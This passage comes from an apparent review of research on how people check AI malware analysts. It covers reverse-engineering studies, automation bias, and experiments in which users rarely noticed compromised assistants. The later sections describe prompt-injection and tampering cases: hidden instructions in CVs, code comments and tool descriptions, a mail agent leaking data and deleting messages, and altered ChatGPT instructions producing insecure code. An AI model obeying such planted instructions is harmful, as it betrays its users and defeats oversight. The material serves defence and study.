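| People who had seen 70% of the blocks after 30% of their time | 36.0% | 69.4% |

The difference in time is partly a result of the study's design, because the researchers classed anyone who finished within 172 minutes as an expert. That cutoff was the slowest time among people who said they did reverse engineering often. The table therefore compares fast people with slow people, and cannot show that skipping code made anyone fast. Skipping code is still a plausible explanation, since only 94 of the 155 blocks mattered to the solutions.

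Some people worked forward from the start of the program, and others worked backward from the success message. The order made no statistically detectable difference to how long they took. A reviewer can use whichever suits the question, and working backward from a suspicious function call is often the natural choice.

The last row of the table can be reconciled with the interviews, in which every participant wanted an overview. They mostly meant lists of strings and function calls, which an expert can get without reading most of the code. A full first pass might also be more common in large programs than in the puzzles, which were small and shown on a blurred screen that discouraged quick glances.

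Reviewers should be careful about dismissing code as quickly as these experts did. The irrelevant code in the puzzles handled errors or carried out commands unrelated to the solution. The puzzles did not test disguised malicious code, and a malware author has good reason to make the harmful part look like routine error handling. A reviewer has to skip most of a large program, but they can write down which parts they skipped and why. Thinking that a function looks like error handling is a much weaker reason to skip it than having traced what it does with its input.

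### Small hypotheses and fast tests

In *Decomperson*, Burk, Pagani and colleagues (2022) collected a much larger set of hypotheses through a 24-hour contest. Participants received 23 small programs and tried to write source code that would compile to exactly the same machine instructions. Each submission was in effect a guess about how the original author had written the program. The system compared the submission's compiled instructions with the original's and showed the differences, typically within two seconds.

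The 188 participants made 35,530 submissions, and 91 people recreated at least one program perfectly. Participants worked in small steps. The average edit changed about five lines, and 82% of the edits that the researchers could classify affected a single function. An edit was almost as likely to make the match worse as to make it better, but participants succeeded because each mistake set them back very little.

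Reviewers rarely get an answer in two seconds, but they can still test smaller hypotheses. "This program is a harmless updater" is too broad for any single test, but a reviewer can check "This function writes only to the program's own folder" by reading the code and then watching a test run. If that claim is false, the reviewer also knows exactly which part of the AI's account is wrong.

The contest also shows how a plausible description can be incomplete. Burk and colleagues give the example of a statement that a function averages a list of integers, which leaves out what the function does when the list is empty. Most of an AI analyst's summaries have similar gaps, which are usually harmless. In malware, the omitted case may be the one that matters, such as what the program does after a certain date.

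Most people who registered for the contest were students or hobbyists, and few worked as reverse engineers. The programs also kept their original function names, so the results provide little evidence about how people cope when names are missing and none about how they cope when names are false.

Real analysis is less orderly than the three-phase description. In *A Task Analysis of Static Binary Reverse Engineering for Security*, Nyre-Yu, Butler and Bolstad asked 12 experienced analysts from one large company to think aloud while they looked for a flaw in a small program. The analysts had up to two hours and could not run the program. They kept switching between setting goals, gathering information, making guesses and checking them, and the researchers found no common order. The phases are therefore best treated as a rough description of progress, and it is normal for a reviewer to have to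 return to the overview halfway through an experiment.

The researchers also counted 263 instances of forming a hypothesis in what the analysts said and did, but only 145 of testing or assessing one. The study's method may explain part of that gap, since people may find it easier to voice a guess than to describe a test, and 11 of the 12 analysts said they would have run the program if they could. But a reviewer short of time could easily end up with more guesses than tests too.

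### Keeping track of hypotheses and their sources

Experts find it hard to keep track of their hypotheses. For *Analytic Provenance for Software Reverse Engineers*, Henry (2020) interviewed five reverse engineers from national security organisations, who averaged 8.6 years of experience. One said that of the hypotheses his team comes up with, "8 out of 10 are dead ends", and that the team rarely records them. A colleague may then spend hours on the same dead end.

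The engineers kept notes in text files and slides, with screenshots that were not linked to the code. One said that only two or three things in a colleague's notes would make sense, and that he would then have to go through the code himself. Henry and Peterson (2020), in *Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering*, conclude that engineers struggle to manage hypotheses, organise results and report findings. Henry later built a tool that automatically records an analyst's steps as a diagram, which the analyst can use to return to any earlier state of the work.

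A reviewer can get much of the benefit from a short written record of each important hypothesis. For the Blowfish example, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | This function encrypts data with Blowfish |
| Source of the hypothesis | Constants in the function, with their address in the program |
| What it predicts | 16 rounds, four tables of 256 numbers, and the same output as a published version |
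| Test and result | Ran both versions on a file of zeros; outputs matched |
| Still unknown | Which data the program encrypts, and why |

The source of a hypothesis is the easiest entry to leave out of the record, and in security work it may be the most important. If a string in the file suggested that the program is a backup tool, the reviewer cannot also count that string as confirmation. The reviewer also shouldn't count the AI analyst's agreement if the AI relied on the same string. If the reviewer later finds that an attacker has manipulated the AI's analysis, the record shows which hypotheses came from that analysis and need another look.

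The last entry prevents a different mistake, which is judging whether a program is malicious by the cipher it uses. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, but many legitimate programs also encrypt data, so correctly identifying the cipher provides almost no evidence either way.

### Where false information could enter

None of these studies tested how people respond to AI output that an attacker had manipulated. The following is an inference from how the experts worked and what attackers can put in a file.

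The overview is probably the stage most exposed to manipulation. Nearly all the participants in the Votipka study started with strings and function calls, so they would have seen a cover story like those in the ALIBI experiment early on. The list of imported functions can also mislead because it may be incomplete. One participant recognised a call to GetProcAddress, a Windows function that lets a program look up other functions while it runs, as a common way to keep suspicious calls off that list.

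A false first hypothesis is dangerous mainly because the analyst uses it to choose what to read next. Someone who believes a program is a backup tool will open the functions that copy files, and may find that they work as expected. The evidence against the hypothesis could be in a function the analyst had no reason to open. Reviewers can reduce this risk by reading at least one function for a reason unrelated to the program's supposed purpose, such as the function's size or a call in it that the purpose doesn't explain.

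An AI summary supplies a ready-made first hypothesis at the same stage. Developers already design summaries for this use. *BinXSight* (2026) presents a tool that summarises compiled programs. The 27 participants in its user study, including 15 professionals with at least seven years of experience, rated the summaries favourably, and the paper concludes that the tool helps people quickly gain a first understanding of an unknown program. The ratings don't measure whether the participants would notice a false summary. Testing that requires experiments on reverse engineers working with language models.

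The closest thing to an AI summary in the older studies is the written description of a program that Nyre-Yu and colleagues gave their analysts. It said that the program would unlock a device if the user's password gave full administrator rights or if the last password check was recent enough. The description did not cover the flaw, which let anyone unlock the device without a valid password by starting the program with more than five arguments (values typed after the program's name). All 12 analysts investigated the password check and the timing rule, but only four found the flaw.

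This doesn't prove that the description misled them, because the task itself directed them to the unlocking checks, they had limited time, and no comparison group worked without the description. Several of them checked for themselves the description's advice about which functions they could ignore, and that practice is worth copying. When an AI analyst reports that part of a program is irrelevant, the reviewer should test this claim, because accepting it removes that code from the review.

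A wrong name chosen at one stage of the analysis can cause mistakes at the next. Fourteen participants in the Votipka study renamed variables as they worked, which makes the surrounding code easier to read. If an AI analyst chooses the names, a wrong guess in one function can make every function that calls it look harmless. The AI's names should therefore be visibly marked until a person confirms them.

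An attacker could also plant beacons for the reviewer to find during scanning, such as constants from a well-known library or error messages from a real product. The reviewer can test a beacon by checking whether the program uses it, as the malware in the earlier example used its list of websites. A string that no code refers to may be an innocent leftover, but it isn't evidence of what the program does.

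Experiments are harder to corrupt because the attacker has to control how the program actually behaves, although malware can still behave harmlessly when it detects a test. One malware analyst in the Votipka study edited a program so that its check for a debugger always came back negative. A poorly chosen experiment can also mislead. If an AI analyst runs a program with no network connection and reports that it made no connections, the test could not have produced any other result. Before accepting an experiment as support for a benign verdict, the reviewer should be able to name a result that would have counted against that verdict.

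## Keeping an independent judgement once the AI has answered

When the AI analyst gives a reviewer their first hypothesis, it presents it as a conclusion with supporting reasons. If that conclusion is wrong, the reviewer may still accept it, because they look at less evidence than they otherwise would or interpret the evidence to fit. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1990s and have tested several ways to reduce it.

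### The early experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment on automation bias in 1999. Students flew a simulated flight while watching several instruments and doing other tasks. Some had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and the rest had only the instruments. The computer was very reliable, but when it failed to announce an event, students with the computer missed the event more often than those without it. When it recommended a wrong action, many students followed the recommendation even though accurate instruments contradicted it.

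Everyone in the experiment could see the correct information, but this did not protect people from the computer's mistakes. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' proposed explanation that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think carefully about all the information they have.

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed such errors to limited attention. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their account, people skip their own checks when a system seems to have a task covered, especially when they are busy. Security analysts are busy most of the time, and Tilbury and Flowerday warn in *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (2024) that more automation increases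 this risk for them.

If limited attention is the cause, even a little extra work should discourage people from correcting an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people that supports this. Participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. A review tool that lets people accept a verdict with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it will therefore probably increase over-reliance.

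### When newer systems are wrong

The best recent experiments come from medicine, where physicians also have to judge a machine's conclusion against evidence they can examine themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

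The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced group rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so even they misjudged more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. The gap between right and wrong suggestions probably overstates the harm done by the wrong ones, because the right ones may have improved the radiologists' accuracy.

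Training in AI may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which trained physicians could choose whether to use a language model's advice, which was error-free for one group and contained errors for the other. According to AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, the group with error-free advice scored 84.9% and the other group scored 14 percentage points lower. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measured the effect of the errors, although the newsletter attributes the drop to AI exposure itself.

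*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on when people change their minds. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. After each answer, they saw a language model's answer with citations, judged whether each source supported it, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

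Whether a physician changed their answer depended heavily on the citations.

| Situation | No citation seemed to support the AI | At least one citation seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept their own answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

The second row is based on only 48 decisions. The physicians also judged the citations themselves, so those who already doubted their own answer may have been quicker to see support for the AI's. Even so, the table shows why higher average accuracy should not reassure a reviewer much when facing an attacker, who needs only the cases in the bottom right cell and can try to create more of them.

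### Reverse engineers working with a language model

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, February 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to malware review. The researchers recorded 109 hours of work by 48 reverse engineers, half of whom described themselves as experts and half as novices. Each person analysed two programs of 26 functions each, one that imitated a server and one that managed encrypted files. They had access to a language model for one of the two programs, chosen at random.

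The participants had to explain in writing how someone could read a protected file. They had a decompiler but could not run the programs. For the program with AI help, they could ask the model to summarise a function, identify a known algorithm, suggest names or look for vulnerabilities, and they could also chat with it. Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8, and the main measure was

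understanding rate = score ÷ minutes spent

With the AI, the novices' average rate rose from about 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, a 98.55% increase in the unrounded figures. Their rate with the AI did not differ significantly from the experts' rate. The experts' average rose slightly, but not significantly. With only 24 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit for experts.

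The experts who used the AI were more than twice as fast as those without it on four functions that implemented well-known algorithms, but took several times as long on two functions with custom logic. The AI is likely to save a reviewer time on a standard cipher, but may slow the reviewer down on code specific to one piece of malware.

The AI also increased the number of names, comments and data types that people added to the code, from 54 to 84 on average for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices. People who wrote more of these themselves tended to understand the program better, but additions written by the AI showed no such relationship. Yet the AI's function names were right 85% of the time for known algorithms, against 66% for people. For other functions, the difference was not significant.

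Basque and colleagues suggest that writing a name helps because the analyst has to commit to an idea of what the function does. This explanation fits well with the finding that people who asked the AI for a summary and then renamed the function themselves tended to have higher understanding rates. A reviewer can do the same by reading the summary, checking it against the code and then choosing a name instead of accepting the AI's suggestion.

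The AI's mistakes were most harmful when participants asked it to find vulnerabilities. Three participants reported a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write past the end of its allotted memory, but the program had none. The AI had suggested the overflow to all three, each time in a different function. They spent more than three times as long as average on those functions.

### How much the experiment proves

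The three false reports don't show that the AI made people more likely to misunderstand a program. Of the 96 explanations, 20 contained at least one misunderstanding, 10 with AI and 10 without. Even if the AI had no effect on inventions of this kind, all three would occur with AI about one time in eight by chance. The AI was clearly the source of these three mistakes, but three cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

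People who used the vulnerability feature more had lower scores, but participants used it only 34 times in total, and analysts who were already struggling may have turned to it because nothing else had worked. The link between names and understanding could also run the other way, since people can name a function more easily once they understand it. The result for novices is much stronger evidence than these correlations because the researchers assigned access to the AI at random.

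The models were mostly from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current models are much more capable and would probably invent fewer flaws in programs this small. That would make the tool more useful, but people wouldn't necessarily get better at rejecting its remaining errors, since a reviewer who has rarely seen the AI fail has less reason to check it.

Nobody in the experiment was trying to deceive the AI, and the programs contained no disguised code, so the result for novices doesn't show whether a novice with AI can safely review hostile files. One expert in the study worried that novices would "reverse a lot of programs without actually understanding what's going on". The novices' scores are evidence against the strongest version of that worry, but the study did not measure whether they could spot a well-made false explanation.

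### Smaller studies of security work

One experiment accidentally came close to testing the effect of a false explanation. In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, Yang, Grandel and colleagues asked 40 people, mostly students, questions about four short pieces of decompiled code. For each piece, participants saw either the decompiler's ordinary output or a version with variable names and types suggested by an AI tool called DIRTY. The suggestions made no significant difference to overall accuracy or speed, but participants preferred the suggested names.

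In one function, DIRTY had swapped two suggestions, putting the name and type of a comparison function on the wrong variable. Nearly everyone who saw the ordinary output correctly matched the variables to their purposes, while nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's version got it wrong. Those who answered correctly had mostly looked at how the code used each variable. One of them wrote that the line containing the call was "at odds with the type information". Those who answered incorrectly had mostly relied on the suggested names and types.

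Across all the questions, people who answered wrongly also rated DIRTY's suggested types as more helpful than people who answered correctly did. So a reviewer's feeling that the AI's labels have made the code clear is poor evidence that they have understood it. In this case, one line of code was enough to expose the mistake, and anyone who followed the variable to where the program used it would have found that line.

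In *REx86*, Lea, Ghawaly and colleagues (2025) tested a small language model they had trained to explain machine instructions. In a teaching lab, 43 students had up to three hours to work out the purpose of a harmless imitation of malware, which planted evidence on a computer to suggest that its user liked squirrels. The solve rate was 53% with the trained model, 31% with the same model before the extra training, and 33% with no AI. These differences were not statistically significant, and different results from a few students could have reversed them. Students with the trained model reported a better understanding of individual lines than those with the original. On average, neither group agreed that the model had improved their understanding of the whole program.

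AI help can also make people's answers more alike. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, gave security tasks to 11 master's students without AI and 10 with access to a language model. The students with the model did better on routine questions. For example, 88% of them recognised one legitimate email as harmless, compared with 18% of those without AI. Their answers were also more uniform, and they did worse on one hard question about choosing a defence. The groups were too small, and too different in age, for firm conclusions. Still, when two reviewers have read the same AI verdict, their agreement should not count as two independent opinions.

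People can also be too sceptical of AI. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) gave 57 master's students eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Center and varied whether the final recommendation appeared to come from a human expert or an AI. Students tended to disagree with the recommendation more when they thought it came from an AI. Teaching reviewers to be suspicious of AI in general could make this worse and lead them to reject correct warnings about malware.

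### Recording a view before seeing the verdict

The simplest way to protect an independent judgement is to form one before seeing the AI's. Psychologists call this a form of cognitive forcing, which means adding a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on whether language models trust security tools too much, reviews the research on people and reports that deciding first reduces over-reliance. But when Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several kinds of cognitive forcing in 2021, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

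Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer protects it only partly. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues all did this, yet when the AI contradicted a correct answer with a wrong one, they abandoned their own in 17 of 48 cases. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a similar test in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and giving up a correct judgement in 38.

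The paper reports this as an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 divided by 560). The 560 includes all the assessments in which the AI was right, so the rate among cases with misleading advice must have been higher. Time pressure did not change how often experts followed bad advice, but it seems to have made the resulting errors larger. Neither medical study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so they can't show how much the initial decision helped.

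In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial comparing clinicians who used AI as a first opinion with those who used it as a second opinion. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that both approaches led to better diagnoses than conventional resources, and that clinicians working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. Seeing the AI's answer first is therefore not always harmful, at least when the AI is usually right and nobody is manipulating it.

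The experiment by Basque and colleagues provides the strongest argument against making reviewers wait. Of the ten participants with the highest understanding rates, nine had asked all their questions about a function on their first visit to it. People who worked this way averaged 0.13 points per minute, compared with 0.08 for all users. They may have been quicker because they were more skilled, or because people who understand a function have no reason to return and ask more. But if early help does save time, a rule against it would slow reviewers down.

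A reviewer can keep most of that benefit by hiding only the AI's verdict and its overall account of the program. They can still ask what a particular function does, or whether it implements a known cipher, and check the answer in the code. The name of a cipher is unlikely to bias the review, whereas a statement that the program is a legitimate backup tool can influence how the reviewer interprets everything they read afterwards.

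The record needs only a provisional verdict, the two or three facts that support it and the most important open question. If the reviewer changes their mind after seeing the AI's verdict, they should write down which fact changed it. For example, they could write "The AI pointed out that this function runs only after the user clicks a button, and I confirmed that in the code", but not "The AI's explanation makes sense", which is not a fact about the program.

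Besides taking time, this practice may make reviewers too attached to their first answer. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the physician was wrong and the AI was right in 171 cases, and the physician did not adopt the AI's answer in 61 of them. When the two answers disagree, reviewers should therefore examine the point in dispute without assuming that either is correct. An early record is useful even if it turns out to be wrong, because a colleague can see what the reviewer thought before the AI influenced them.

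### Revealing the case in stages

Forensic examiners have a similar problem. An examiner who knows that the police have a suspect may see a match in an unclear fingerprint more easily than one who doesn't. Some laboratories therefore use a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. Other case information comes later, and only if needed. The examiner also records any change to the original findings, so that others can see what prompted it.

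Malware review could borrow this idea, although it remains a proposal without a direct test. The stages might be as follows.

| Stage | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer records before continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code from a few selected functions, and the record of a test run | What the program can do, and what remains unclear |
| 2 | The file's product name, description, comments and other claims about itself | Which behaviour the claims explain, and which they don't |
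| 3 | The AI's descriptions of individual functions | Any description that conflicts with the code |
| 4 | The AI's verdict, confidence and reasons | The final verdict, and the fact behind any change |

The order separates the influence of the claims in the file from that of the AI. Suppose a reviewer describes a program as capturing the screen and sending the images away, and then learns that the file is named as a security product. They can ask whether the name explains the behaviour. A reviewer who sees the name first may never describe the behaviour in neutral terms, because "remote support feature" comes to mind at once.

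Experts use strings to find interesting code quickly, so hiding every string until the second stage would take away one of their best tools. A reasonable compromise is to show ordinary strings, such as web addresses and commands, at the start and hold back text that describes the program or presents it as harmless. A person or software then has to sort the strings, and will sometimes make mistakes.

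The procedure also requires a tool that can hold back the AI's output, but many products display the verdict at the top of the page. Some AI systems also comment while a person is still working. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a medical system that made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information, and reports a sign of over-reliance. If a security tool does this, the reviewer should be able to turn the comments off until they have formed their own view. In a large centre, a colleague who has not seen the AI's report could do the first stage, but that takes a second person's time.

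### Warnings about errors

Adding a warning takes much less effort than changing a procedure. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments with an invented medical task. Participants had to say whether a tissue sample contained more dark or more light cells, while a simulated AI recommended an answer. Ten of the 60 samples had one particular mix of colours, and the AI was wrong on all ten. The task was easy enough for people to notice the mistakes.

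These were the error rates on the samples where the AI gave wrong advice:

| Experiment | Participants | AI, no warning | AI, with information about errors | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 29% | 13% when told "20% wrong"; 20% when told "80% correct" | Not tested |
| 2 | 198 | About 30% | About 17% after a general warning | Not tested |
| 3 | 243 | 35% | 32% after a general warning | 4% |

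In the first experiment, the message about the AI's errors seemed better than the equivalent message about its accuracy, but not by a statistically significant amount. The only significant difference was between the group told "20% wrong" and the group given no information, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. Describing reliability as a risk of error is still sensible, since it takes no extra effort and did not make people perform worse when the AI was right.

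The third experiment repeated the second with more people, and the warning no longer made a significant difference while the AI was giving advice. People with no AI made errors on 4% of the same samples. Most participants in the AI groups said they had noticed errors, and their average estimate of the error rate, about 20%, was close to the true rate of 16.7%, but they still followed the AI on samples they could have judged correctly themselves.

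The warning had some effect after the researchers switched the AI off. The unwarned group then misjudged 24% of the type of sample the AI had got wrong, compared with 15% for the warned group and 6% for people who had never had AI advice. People had apparently learned the AI's mistake and kept making it on their own. If the same happens in security work, a reviewer who has seen hundreds of an AI analyst's verdicts may miss the same things the AI misses, even when working without it.

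These participants were students and online volunteers, whereas a real reviewer has more knowledge and more at stake. A warning tied to the case, such as "The reasons for this verdict come from text in the file", may also work better than a general "AI can make mistakes" at the start of a session, because the reviewer then knows what to check. Vicente and Matute also cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early on followed its advice less, although a bad first impression can make people too reluctant to use the AI at all.

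### When explanations help

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations safeguard a reviewer's judgement, although they do give the reviewer something to check. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance, others in which they increased it, and a meta-analysis that found no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

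*Trusting the Tool* points to a condition that explains part of this disagreement. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is much easier than doing the task alone. If checking is nearly as much work as the task itself, people are likely to judge the explanation by how convincing it sounds. This fits the attention account, since a busy person will do an easy check and skip a difficult one.

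Suppose an AI analyst says that a program is a legitimate monitoring product and that its screen captures are part of normal support work. The reviewer would have to analyse most of the program to check this. Now suppose the AI supports the same verdict by saying that one named function saves screen captures to a local folder and that no other function reads that folder. The reviewer can open the function, search for other uses of the folder and watch a test run. If the program sends the images to an unknown server, the explanation has helped the reviewer reject the verdict.

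References to evidence can be just as misleading as general explanations. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians rating its citations thought at least one supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. It was therefore reasonable there to trust supported answers more. This is much less reasonable when an attacker has written the source, because the AI can then accurately quote a false claim.

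The reviewer has to check whether a quoted claim is true, not only whether it is in the file. A good report would make this easier by stating where in the program each reason for its conclusion is found, whether that reason comes from the program's behaviour or from the file's description of itself, and what observation would prove it wrong.

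## Noticing that an AI assistant has been turned against its user

In the previous section's experiments on automation bias, the AI gave wrong answers that no attacker had chosen. When an attacker has influenced the assistant, the user also has to notice that something is wrong with the assistant itself. Researchers have begun to compromise assistants on purpose to test whether people notice.

### Nine compromised assistants

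In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people recruited online work with AI agents that the researchers had compromised. The team built a platform called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), with realistic materials such as a working email inbox and job applicants' CVs. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attacks succeeded in 98.9% of trial runs, so nearly every participant faced one that worked.

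In five of the nine scenarios, something the agent read contained hidden instructions. Invisible text in a CV moved one applicant up the ranking, for example, and a comment in a program skewed the agent's assessment of the code. The other four scenarios involved the agent's memory or its tools. One mail agent read a malicious email, sent private information to the attacker and deleted both messages. A trip-planning agent added $10 to one company's fares because a tool's description included an instruction to do so.

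Each participant completed three scenarios and saw one kind of warning. Some saw a single notice at the start, and others saw a small reminder beside every reply. The rest got an alert when the output looked suspicious, and had to stop and acknowledge it. The table shows how often people noticed anything odd. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages and group sizes, with three scenarios per person.

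| Warning | Everyone | IT and technical workers | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% (47 of 549) | 6.8% (14 of 207) | 9.6% (33 of 342) |
| Reminder beside every reply | 20.0% (36 of 180) | 18.4% (16 of 87) | 21.5% (20 of 93) |
| Alert that interrupts | 25.0% (45 of 180) | 22.2% (14 of 63) | 26.5% (31 of 117) |

"Noticed" here means that the participant answered "Yes" or "Unsure" when asked whether anything in the agent's output seemed unusual or questionable, so someone who only disliked the style of a letter would count. A stricter measure required the participant to describe correctly how the attack worked. Participants did so in 2.7% of attempts with the notice at the start and 17.2% with the interrupting alert. The paper sometimes presents the 2.7% as a result for all users, but it applies only to the weakest warning.

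The paper also describes 8.6% as a share of participants, but the figure fits only a share of attempts. Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed something. Neither percentage shows what participants did next, since they could find the output odd and still use it.

Both stronger warnings, the reminder and the alert, worked better than the notice at the start, which only 24% of the people who received it noticed. The difference between the reminder and the alert is much less certain, because a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in four even if the two worked equally well. The alert also revealed part of the answer, since it appeared when the output was suspicious, but people still reported nothing odd in three-quarters of the attempts where it appeared.

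Two features of the study weaken these comparisons. The paper describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but its results use groups of 183, 60 and 60, without explaining the difference. Every scenario also contained an attack, so the study could not measure how often people would report something odd about an honest agent.

### Programmers with a tampered ChatGPT

In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) measured what people did by examining the work they handed in. The 21 participants, mostly graduate students with security training, used ChatGPT to write two short programs, one that stored website comments in a database and one that encrypted text.

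For eight participants, the researchers had changed the custom instructions, the user's standing requests added to every prompt, so that ChatGPT wrote code with security flaws. The other 13 had a malicious browser extension that left the code on the screen unchanged but could put a flawed version on the clipboard when a participant pressed the copy button.

Seven of the eight and ten of the 13 submitted both planted flaws. Only two of the 21 participants reported anything unusual, and neither reported an attack. One wrote that the ChatGPT site lacked a secure connection, but still submitted flawed code. The other noticed unexpected code after pasting, assumed that a previous participant had left it on the clipboard, and submitted clean code.

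The EviLLM study had no group using an untampered ChatGPT, so some participants might have submitted code with similar flaws anyway. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), ten professional developers did a database task without an AI tool, and nine wrote code open to SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker enter database commands where the program expects ordinary input. The EviLLM result is good evidence that people failed to notice tampering, but weaker evidence of how much worse the tampering made their code.

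### Whether experts do worse

Li and colleagues claim that experts are more susceptible than other people, which they call the "Expert's Paradox", but their figures do not establish this. With the notice at the start, the rates were 6.8% for experts and 9.6% for everyone else. The paper reports no significance test for this gap, and one that large would appear about one time in four even if expertise made no difference. Combining all three warnings gives 12.3% for experts and 15.2% for everyone else, a difference that chance could also explain.

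The definition of an expert is loose too. The paper describes its 119 experts as having advanced IT or coding expertise, but 119 is also the number of participants with IT or technical jobs, which need not involve security. The largest gap between experts and others came in a scenario where an agent recommended a malicious software package. None of the experts noticed anything, while 8.1% of the others did, which would fit three people out of 37. The researchers also gave the coding scenarios to people with relevant backgrounds, so many of the "others" could probably code.

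The difference by education was clearer. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something 4.6% of the time, compared with 10.7% for those with less education, a statistically significant gap. But a doctorate in another field doesn't indicate skill in security.

In the EviLLM study, people with more programming expertise missed slightly fewer flaws, but the difference was not significant. Oh and colleagues studied 20 professional developers, eight of whom worked in security. The developers used coding assistants that the researchers had trained to suggest four insecure pieces of code. With an assistant that wrote whole passages, the security specialists accepted 11 of 16 planted flaws and the other developers accepted 22 of 24. With an assistant that only completed lines, the specialists accepted 9 of 16 and the others accepted 4 of 24.

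These groups are tiny and their results conflict, so the claim that experts do worse remains unproven. The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that expertise is not dependable protection. Most of the specialists knew about the security issues in the tasks but said they had concentrated on making the code work in the time available. A reviewer who has to close a case quickly could easily do the same.

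### Checking the output and checking the process

Li and colleagues suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's output and assume that the process behind it is sound. This explanation of their result is speculative, since the gap it explains may not exist. But the distinction between output and process is useful to a reviewer because a corrupted process can produce good-looking output. In the EviLLM browser test, a participant who carefully read the code on the screen would have found nothing wrong, because the extension changed only the copied code.

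People tend to dispute an assistant's advice more than its motives, even after a warning about those motives. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with an assistant that secretly pushed people towards harmful choices. Participants who received warnings disputed the substance of its advice in 28.4% of their 1,927 messages and challenged its motives in 4.6%.

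For a report on a suspicious file, the two kinds of check might look like this:

| Checking the output | Checking the process |
|---|---|
| Is the explanation technically correct? | What text did the model read, and did any of it contain instructions? |
| Does the verdict follow from the reasons? | Did the agent use the tools it needed, and did it do anything outside its task? |
| Does the report cover the important functions? | Has anyone changed the agent's standing instructions, stored notes or tool descriptions? |
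| Is the recommended action sensible? | Does the report on the screen match the one in the system's log? |

Reviewers often lack access to the settings and logs, so a centre has to decide who will check them. It should not assume that it will be notified of a change. Ryu and colleagues found in June 2025 that someone could alter a ChatGPT account's custom instructions from another continent without triggering a notification. An unexplained change to the settings is more serious than one bad report because it casts doubt on every verdict since the change.

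### What suspicion involves

In *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion*, Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014) define suspicion as a temporary state with three components that occur together: uncertainty, extra thinking about possible explanations, and a perception that someone may intend harm. They also argue that trust inhibits suspicion. Their definition helps explain why people miss these attacks. The EviLLM participant who blamed the clipboard had noticed a discrepancy and thought of an explanation, but never considered that somebody might have caused it on purpose.

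Suspicion in this sense differs from distrust, because a suspicious person has not yet decided. *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017), a report for the US Air Force, includes a questionnaire that separates the two. In one item, people imagine that their computer slows down during a search. Carrying on because it is probably nothing counts as trust, and shutting the computer down at once, certain that something is very wrong, counts as paranoia. Worrying about a hacker and trying to think of reasons for the slowness both count towards suspicion. A reviewer who finds something odd in an AI analyst's report needs to respond with suspicion, because rejecting the report outright would leave the question about the file unanswered.

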